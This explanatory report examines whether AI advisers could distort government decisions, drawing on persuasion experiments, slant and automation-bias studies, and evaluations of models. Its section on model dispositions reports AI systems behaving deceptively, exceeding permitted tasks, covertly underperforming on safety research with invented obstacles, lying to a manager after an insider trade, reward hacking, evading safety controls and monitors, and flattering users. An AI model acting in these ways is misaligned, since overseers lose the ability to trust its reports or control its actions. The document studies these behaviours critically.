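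Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that an AI with all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

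The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones. If so, an official who keeps asking a chatbot for more evidence could get a brief that is more convincing but less accurate, without anyone intending to deceive her.

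Developers can also make a model more persuasive without making it bigger. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently in the later stages. That is slightly more than the gain the researchers would expect from using a hundred times as much computing power. A company could therefore change its chatbot's influence over officials in a routine update, perhaps without meaning to.

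*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people unusually good at persuasion. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The first three used ten British policy questions, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The debaters chose the questions, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

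| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points, still about 4 points less than the AI did.

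The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Normally it answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion well in both humans and AI, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

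This suggests that the format of advice matters. The AI has its full advantage when an official reads its long briefs alone, but loses much of it when a minister insists on a single page or hears the advice aloud in a meeting.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they think, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is an easier decision than dismissing a colleague.

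Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversation, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers checked about four and a half months later.

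These experiments show that today's models can already beat expert human advocates in text, which supports one part of the argument about misaligned advisers. They offer much less support for the claim that an AI could talk a leader into disaster. A 13-point change might take someone from mild disagreement to mild agreement on a policy question. Of the people who began opposed to the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. But many people hold their views on policy loosely, while someone's opinion of a trusted colleague rests on years of experience.

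The experiments also leave out earned trust and control over information, the most important factors according to the LessWrong post. Participants talked to an AI with no record of helping them, and they could get information elsewhere as soon as they finished.

### Models with an unannounced slant

In gradual drift, nobody tells the model to persuade anyone, and officials do not know that it is biased. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that came close to this situation. In it, 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, played the mayor of a city. Each participant divided leftover funds between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, discussed the plan with a chatbot, and then made a final allocation. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got one with hidden instructions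 to favour liberal or conservative positions.

Participants moved towards the chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party. Between their first and final budgets, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved, on average, about 8.4% of the city's budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans' services. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot moved about the same share in the other direction. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the clearest changes were in education and veterans' services for the Democrats, and in public safety and education for the Republicans.

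The three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but emphasised different things. For example, the conservative one talked more about citizens' safety, and the liberal one about a fairer society. A rent control brief that always opens with new construction is slanted in the same way.

In a second task, participants used the chatbots to learn about obscure political topics. On topics that liberals usually support, such as an old wildlife law, the neutral chatbot made members of both parties more supportive, and the liberal chatbot had no detectable additional effect. A ministry that compared a suspect model with a supposedly neutral one could therefore miss a slant that both share.

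The mayor's task is more like official work than a political argument with a stranger is. But the city was imaginary, participants had to send the chatbot at least three messages, and the researchers had prompted the biased chatbots to favor a particular side. They used GPT-3.5, an old model, and measured only the immediate effect. A commercial model with a milder bias would probably influence people less in one conversation.

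Writing assistants can influence people who never ask for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text in favour, some had one that suggested text against, and others wrote alone. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

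Several of the same researchers ran two further experiments, reported in Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions with biased AI suggestions. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that it was biased. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about an eighth of the scale, close to the immediate effect of an open argument with an AI in the British studies, although the two measures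 aren't strictly comparable.

It is unclear why this happens. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* says the researchers' explanation is that people effectively write the biased views themselves, and writing something down can change what a person believes. But Particle.news reports that opinions shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Reading the suggestions may have been enough, perhaps because they brought some reasons to mind before others.

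Whether the effect comes from typing an opinion or just from reading it matters for officials, who often write in support of positions they did not choose. A civil servant who drafts a speech for her minister knows that the views are not her own, so typing them may affect her less than it affected people who were stating their own opinions. If reading is enough, knowing this protects her less. The AI's suggestions could also change the speech the public hears without changing her own mind.

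### Whether warnings help

Warning government staff that AI can be biased may not stop it from changing their opinions. Williams-Ceci and her co-authors gave some participants such a warning before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning prevented the shift in opinion, according to Digital Watch.

Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether their chatbot had been biased, though they did not test the effect of a warning. About 54% of those who had used a biased chatbot recognised the bias. The researchers found no sign that these people were influenced less than the others, but the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest difference. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons. This is weak evidence that education would help, because the study did not teach participants about AI, and people who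 know more about it may differ in many other ways.

A general warning that a model may be biased could easily fail even if officials believe it, because they still wouldn't know whether to give more weight to tenants or to builders. With a more specific warning, for instance that the model usually puts construction first and tenants last, they would know which bias to correct for.

People can absorb a bias through repetition. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time saw a biased AI's answer before they could change their own. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and hardly ever when it matched. Working with the AI also made their own judgements more biased. Judging faces is not much like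 making policy, but repeated exposure to an AI's answers is closer to officials' daily use of a tool than a single conversation is.

### Officials, officers and lawyers

Professional training might protect officials from bad advice. Researchers have mostly tested this with simple algorithms. They look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

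Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whose participants included Dutch civil servants, did not find a general tendency to trust machines blindly (automation bias). This is reassuring about simple predictions, but a chatbot that discusses a problem and explains its advice may affect people differently.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of officials, those who have just become comfortable with a chatbot may be most at risk of over-relying on it. The study compared different people and did not train anyone, so it doesn't show that a short training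 course would increase over-reliance.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. All participants did the same task, in which they had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw an opinion attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

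The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the public did. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched almost equally often in both cases. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may be part of the reason.

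However, part of the difference between the cadets and the public may reflect skill at recognising aircraft rather than better judgement about AI. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is about what they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. The timing also weakens the comparison, because the public had taken the test in 2022, when most people had never used a chatbot.

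If skill protects people, officials should be safest on questions they know well and most exposed on unfamiliar ones, which are also where they most need advice. A finance minister may spot a bad tax forecast but have no idea whether a claim about a new virus is plausible.

Reliable systems can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This is consistent with the concern that a misaligned adviser would earn trust on ordinary questions and then abuse it. It also means that people using a better chatbot will not necessarily make better decisions on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

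Rejecting good advice can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Teaching officials to distrust every machine would produce more mistakes of this kind.

AI advice can also improve official decisions. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) worked with American courts on a tool for checking default judgments, which are rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. The tool compares each case with the legal requirements and cites documents to support its recommendations. In a test with 66 law students, it reduced errors by up to 62% and review time by up to 34%. The gains were largest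 on requirements that involved a lot of searching.

Those figures are the best results, not the average, and the students had more time than court staff do. But they show that advice can improve decisions when a question has a correct answer that the reader can look up. The slant in a rent control brief is harder to deal with, because a citation can show that a fact is true but not that it belongs at the top.

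AI advice can also reach decision-makers who do not use AI. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long field experiment that gave some patients access to generative AI before they saw a doctor. The doctors' decisions shifted toward the AI's advice. A minister who refuses to use a chatbot could be influenced in a similar way by lobbyists, constituents and members of parliament who have consulted one. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor usually wants to satisfy one patient, whereas a minister hears from many people who want different things.

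### Whose advice people want

People might resist bad advice by choosing advisers who share their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care more about an adviser's reasons or its conclusions. They gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

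One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who valued kindness above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because it would show that she cared. A second recommended it because it would help her reputation. The third told her to stay home, arguing that caring for her friend also meant not overextending herself.

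Participants chose the third kind of adviser most often, in 40% of cases, although it recommended the opposite of what their values seemed to favour. They chose the adviser that matched both their reasons and their conclusion in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their conclusion in 29%. This seems to be evidence against the fear that people only want a machine to agree with them. Sweden's prime minister, who asks chatbots whether his government should do the opposite of what it plans, may not be unusual in wanting to hear opposing advice.

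But the result could also help a manipulative adviser. If people are happy to hear an opposing conclusion in the language of their own values, an AI could move a minister away from her policy by telling her that her principles require the change. Park and colleagues did not test this, because they asked which adviser people would consult, not whether anyone changed a decision. They also inferred participants' preferred choices from the questionnaire. Someone who values kindness may still have thought that staying at home was right, in which case the third adviser was agreeing with her.

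People became more cautious when an AI would do more than advise. In a later set of tasks, participants refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when the AI would only advise them, 27% when it would draft a message for them and 38% when it would act on their behalf. Their earlier preference for an adviser that disagreed with them also disappeared. Participants with stronger values were more likely to refuse to consult an AI or let it draft for them, which might make committed politicians harder to influence. However, these were hypothetical choices with no deadline, and an official who is short of time may accept a draft that she would have refused in the experiment.

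Asking the adviser for its reasons offers limited protection against wrong advice. Park and colleagues cite earlier research showing that explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is correct.

### From experiments to government

Most participants in these experiments used an AI once, while a government official may use one every day for years. The effect of a single conversation fades, but later conversations may renew it.

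Suppose an official talks to a slanted model once a month. Each conversation moves her view by 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains a month later, roughly as in the 2025 British study. If a new conversation only restores the original effect, her view will vary between 4 and 10 points from where it started. If the effects add up, it will eventually vary between about 7 and 17 points.

If conversations were daily and their effects faded at the same rate, adding the effects together would give a shift of more than 300 points on a 100-point scale. The effects therefore cannot keep adding up in this way, but the experiments don't show where they would stop. An official might get bored with the model's usual arguments, or come to see them as common sense.

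The stakes are also different. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people trust algorithms less as decisions become more important, so a president would probably be more careful about a war than a survey participant is about an imaginary budget. But Horowitz and Kahn also note that people are more likely to over-rely on machines when short of time. A military crisis combines high stakes with little time, and it is hard to say which would matter more. Most official decisions involve neither high stakes nor time pressure, and the person who chooses the order of topics in a routine housing brief may give it no more thought than the participants gave to their budgets.

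Officials also work with other people. Suppose a chatbot shifts the first draft of a budget by 8 points, and three colleagues in turn each remove half of the remaining slant. The final version is then off by 1 point. If the colleagues use the same chatbot and don't notice the slant, all 8 points may survive. An experiment on people working alone can't show which outcome is more realistic, and the answer probably varies between departments.

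Together, these differences weaken the evidence for catastrophe more than the evidence for drift. A leader about to do something drastic will usually have time to think, staff who object and strong views of her own, and none of the experiments shows that an AI could overcome all three at once. Gradual drift happens in ordinary work, where officials are often hurried and may not have strong views. The experiments show that a hidden slant can affect people in roughly those conditions.

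### A trial inside government

A government could run a trial with its own staff to find out whether a slant in AI advice still affects decisions in ordinary office work. Researchers have already done similar studies in medicine and law. *Directional AI Advice* followed real medical decisions for a month, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a randomised trial of AI risk assessments for judges, the first of its kind in the field.

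The trial could give officials two versions of the same writing assistant. On housing, for example, one version would put new construction first and the other would put existing tenants first. Both would be accurate, and the department's experts would have to approve both as reasonable. Officials would know that the versions differed but not how. Knowing this should not change the results much, since warnings had little effect on people who used the biased writing assistants.

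Researchers would assign whole teams to one version or the other, because colleagues share drafts. A third set of teams would work without AI, in case both versions had the same slant. The main result would be the department's decision after the usual meetings and reviews, such as how it divided a grant budget. People who did not know which version a team had used would also compare early drafts with final papers, to see how much of any slant the reviews removed.

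The trial would have to be fairly large. In Fisher's mayor experiment, individual changes to one part of the budget typically varied by about 12 points. With the same variation, the trial would need about 565 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. If officials work in teams of ten and teammates' decisions are slightly correlated (a correlation of 0.1), it would need about 1,070 in each group, or about 3,200 across three groups. That is a lot for one ministry but not for a government, since Britain's Redbox chatbot had about twice as many users.

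The trial should last at least a year, to cover a full budget round. Halfway through, the two AI groups would swap versions. If their decisions then moved in the other direction, the model would be the likely cause. If the officials kept favouring the first version's priorities, they might have adopted them as their own. In the final month, everyone would work without the assistant, which would show whether any of the change in their decisions remained.

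If the two versions led to different drafts but the same decisions, ordinary review would be removing the slant, and the case for gradual drift would be much weaker. If the decisions still differed by 2 points after a year, review would not be removing it.

This design could not test a misaligned adviser, because no government should let a deliberately deceptive system advise on its real decisions. There are also too few heads of government to randomise. For them, researchers would have to rely on simulated crises, in which former ministers and their staff work with an AI that sometimes misleads them. The players would know that nobody could die, but they would have relevant experience and colleagues who could tell them they were wrong.

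## What is known about the dispositions of the models

A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, such as hiding mistakes or flattering the user. The politician who wondered whether to trust his AI could not learn its dispositions from its good record, because an AI that lied selectively would have had the same record. He needed evidence from tests and from the conduct of the companies that built it.

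No published evidence shows that a deployed model has pursued a hidden aim through its policy advice. But researchers have found many lesser faults, and several could distort a brief.

### Models that mislead the people they work for

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's standard for safety and alignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

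Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", in which an AI stops before finishing a task, but that a model that persists through obstacles may also exceed its limits. This could explain the overreach without any hidden aim, though OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

Overreach matters most when an AI can act by itself. For an official who only wants advice, an AI's inaccurate reports about its own work are more worrying. If she asks for a review of forty studies, she relies on the AI's statement that it read all forty. It could have read only twelve and still produced a balanced, well-written brief.

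OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published two weeks before the cancellation, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The cases included attempts to evade oversight, invented data, concealed mismatches and files uploaded without the user's consent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases Involving Deception*. Invented data could badly mislead a minister, whatever the cause.

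OpenAI later found a subtler problem in GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released. Its researchers noticed that on safety research tasks the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The blogger thezvi quotes these results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* and considers them extremely alarming.

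In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as suspect but avoided openly refusing them. Instructions to be careful made the performance gap 50% larger, which fits his explanation.

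Even if Williams is right, this comes closer to a biased adviser than the other cases do. The quality of the work depended on the subject, and the user had no way of knowing. A minister might ask for the best arguments for and against regulating AI companies, get a poor effort on one side, and conclude that that side has a weak case. Nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra would handle such a request this way, since the test used coding tasks.

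Models can also lie to a superior when a test gives them a reason to. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 acted as a share trader at a struggling firm. It received an insider tip and sometimes traded on it, though it had been told that its manager disapproved of insider trading. It then usually gave the manager a false reason for the trade. The researchers had created the incentive deliberately, and the model was trying to do its job well. A ministry under pressure to hit a target could create a similar incentive by accident.

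Other companies' models may be worse in this respect. The security company Gray Swan tests for reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score instead of the task's purpose. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two recent Claude models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Presidents have consulted Grok and Gemini, though not necessarily these versions. The test had only 25 scenarios, and a model that reward hacks in a test will not necessarily give dishonest advice about a constitution.

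### What a "low" risk of misalignment means

AI companies publish a "system card" with each major model, a document that describes the model's tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. That rating does not cover slanted or mistaken advice that falls short of catastrophe, even if a model tilted every housing brief in Britain towards builders.

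Anthropic makes the case for the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears in all situations. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on Anthropic being right that its models don't have this kind of misalignment.

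Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, and Anthropic lists it among the limits of its assessment. Such misalignment may be harder to find and do more harm than the company expects. The selective liar is an extreme example, because it would be honest in nearly every situation a tester thought to try. Anthropic also gives a low rating to the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a secret loyalty.

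The assessment focuses more on Anthropic's own use of its models than on customers' use, where the company considers a catastrophe less likely. That focus is reasonable if the main danger is a model that sabotages AI research or escapes from the company's computers. But governments are customers, and the LessWrong story about the politician takes place entirely in a customer's office.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It explains that the company no longer rates the risk "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain of its judgement. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no long-term strategic deception. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model got around safety controls to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what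 the user had authorised. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the monitoring results slightly less reassuring.

Opus 5.5 got the best result so far on Anthropic's main alignment test, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) acknowledges that the testing still has limits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was among the outside groups that tested the model before release, but companies still choose most of the tests and write the conclusions.

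Anthropic again rated the risk as low in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees but worries about how the company reaches its ratings. Each card describes only what has changed since the last full assessment. The new model slightly weakened several supporting claims, and Anthropic judged that the conclusion still held. Through a series of such judgements, the company could keep a conclusion long after the original argument had stopped supporting it.

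### Advice on laws and wars

Few studies test models on work that resembles an official's. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, used 15 Romanian legislative proposals, each with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They gave six models a description of each legal change and asked each model five times to write the most likely memorandum, which produced 450 texts. Another language model then compared each text with the real memorandum and scored it from 1 to 5.

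| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of the arguments | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models did best on laws that carried out European Union directives or amended procedures, because the reasons for such laws follow a familiar pattern. The average closeness for these laws was 4.53. The models did worst on proposals with particular political origins. On a plan to reserve funds for a specific religious institution, they scored 3.93, because they produced plausible reasons from general templates and missed the real ones.

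Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between the quality of its arguments and the accuracy of its facts. It usually identified the right kinds of argument but supported some of them with invented article numbers, wrong dates or imaginary references to institutions. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap" because a well-organised text discourages the reader from checking it. They did not test whether it has this effect on legislative staff.

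Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main danger for legislators is this kind of invention, not a stable ideological lean. Their study gives better evidence of invention than of the absence of a lean, because none of its scores measures whether a text leans left or right. A model could match every official argument and still present them with a slant. The prompt also asked for the most likely reasons, which encouraged the models to guess when they lacked information.

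The scoring has problems too. The judge never gave a score below 3 and tended to score longer texts higher, and the better models wrote about twice as much as the others. A real memorandum is also the sponsor's public case for a bill, so a model that matched it perfectly might have omitted the objections a minister most needed to hear.

Foreign policy tests have found clearer differences between models. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025), working with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios involving escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models had to choose what a given country should do. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. A foreign ministry's choice of supplier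 could therefore affect whether it gets mostly forceful or mostly cautious advice.

The models also tended to recommend less escalation and intervention when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. This might reflect how often their training texts describe American and British interventions. If officials used a model to play the other side in an exercise, they might prepare for a milder opponent than the real one. But the benchmark has no right answers, because a cautious recommendation can be the dangerous one if it tempts an aggressor.

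In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models chose their actions from a range that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and the models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

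These results are poor evidence about what a chatbot would advise a president to do. The models played leaders trying to win, and no voters, generals or allies could restrain them. A player who knows that nobody will die may reasonably take more risks, and a model's training text includes many war stories and games. No humans played for comparison. A president who asked for options would probably receive several, with warnings, and make the final choice.

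The deadline result is still useful because it shows that a model that looks cautious in one version of a crisis can behave very differently in another. Governments often face deadlines in real crises, and a defence ministry that tested a model only on open-ended scenarios would have missed the difference.

### Political slant and the meaning of neutrality

Most popular models lean left by American standards. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Across more than 180,000 judgements, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on average, and even Democrats saw this slant. The answers seemed more neutral when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

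Earlier studies used questionnaires designed for people. Lucau and Voicu cite one in which most of 24 models gave left-of-centre answers to 11 political tests, and another in which 76% of 43 models preferred the Democratic side in the 2024 presidential race. A 2025 test of four leading models on 2,500 political statements placed them all left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. The slant appears across such different methods that it is hard to dismiss as an accident of one test. But officials rarely ask a chatbot whether it supports the death penalty. They ask it to do things like summarise prison statistics, and a slant in a model's stated opinions may or may not affect its summaries.

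People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Many voters support rent control, but most economists doubt it makes housing more affordable overall. A model that gives both views equal space will look biased to economists, and one that follows the economists will look biased to tenants' groups. A model could instead follow average public opinion, but then a ministry in Stockholm and an agency in Texas would need different models.

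Companies often define neutrality as treating both sides alike. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a method that gives a model paired requests from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a health policy, and checks whether it helps equally well with both. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor. Paired requests are a good test for a speechwriting tool, but they reveal less about a brief in which nobody has asked for either side, because a slant there lies in which facts come first.

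Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be neutral in every sense, because people's ideas of neutrality depend on their own views and models learn from text that already contains political choices. They suggest approximations, such as presenting several reasonable positions. This seems right. A supplier cannot prove that its model has no slant, but a government can sensibly ask it to describe how the model tends to treat a given subject. An official who knows this can correct for it, as a prime minister does when an admiral asks for more ships. The American government has nevertheless written neutrality into its rules for buying AI.

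### Agreement with the user

A model can also be biased towards agreeing with its user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so training can reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, including when the users described deceiving or harming somebody.

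*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and regarded it as unbiased, but they considered the disagreeable one highly biased.

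The one-sided choice of facts caused the change in opinion, while the praise mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. A minister who dislikes flattery may therefore still be swayed, because she may not notice that all five studies in an AI adviser's answer support her plan.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 60% chance that her plan is good. A candid adviser endorses 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, so its endorsement should raise her estimate to 86%. A sycophantic adviser endorses 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, so its endorsement should raise her estimate only to 64%. If she mistakes the second adviser for the first, her estimate will be 22 percentage points too high. An objection from either adviser should lower her estimate to 27%, but the sycophantic adviser objects to only 20% of bad plans.

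Leaders are especially exposed to sycophancy because they already hear too much agreement. Their staff owe them their jobs, and colleagues who want promotion have reason to hide their doubts. A chatbot has no career to protect, so in principle it could tell a president that his plan is bad when no one else will. A sycophantic chatbot would instead add to the agreement while seeming independent. When President Lee published Gemini's answer, for example, his critics could not tell how much it reflected the law and how much it reflected his question.

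The disagreeable chatbots challenged people's beliefs directly, whereas the most popular adviser in the study of everyday dilemmas argued against people in terms of their own values. People may accept an opposing conclusion more easily when it does not sound like opposition. A simpler remedy for Sweden's prime minister is to ask the chatbot to argue against his own plan. A sycophantic model will usually do so, because it is what he wants.

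Companies can miss sycophancy in their own tests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that its checks before release had not measured sycophancy specifically, and that the few users who tried the update had seemed to like it.

### Changes by the owner

A model's owner can also deliberately change its answers. In early July 2025 xAI changed the instructions that governed Grok's replies on X, telling it among other things not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, changed the instructions again and apologised. It said the cause was not the underlying language model but an update, active for about 16 hours, that had made Grok imitate extremist posts on X.

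Grok's praise of Hitler was partly an accident, since the company had not asked for it. A less conspicuous change that week was closer to what a government should fear. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, 2025) reports that when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it answered that the threat was polarisation fed by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, one of his favourite subjects. An official who asked about long-term threats on both days would have received different priorities, although no new evidence had appeared in between.

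In the same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when asked what it thought, the model had reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. This could happen without anyone planting a secret loyalty in the model. Users noticed the habit because the model displayed its searches. A model that had absorbed its owner's opinions in training could have repeated them without any search for users to notice.

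FedScoop reports that in February 2026 more than 30 civic groups complained to the White House budget office about Grok's failures of accuracy, neutrality and safety. The Department of Agriculture is nevertheless sponsoring xAI's application for a high-level federal security authorisation. That process examines whether a product protects the government's data, so it would not reveal a change in Grok's answers about birth rates.

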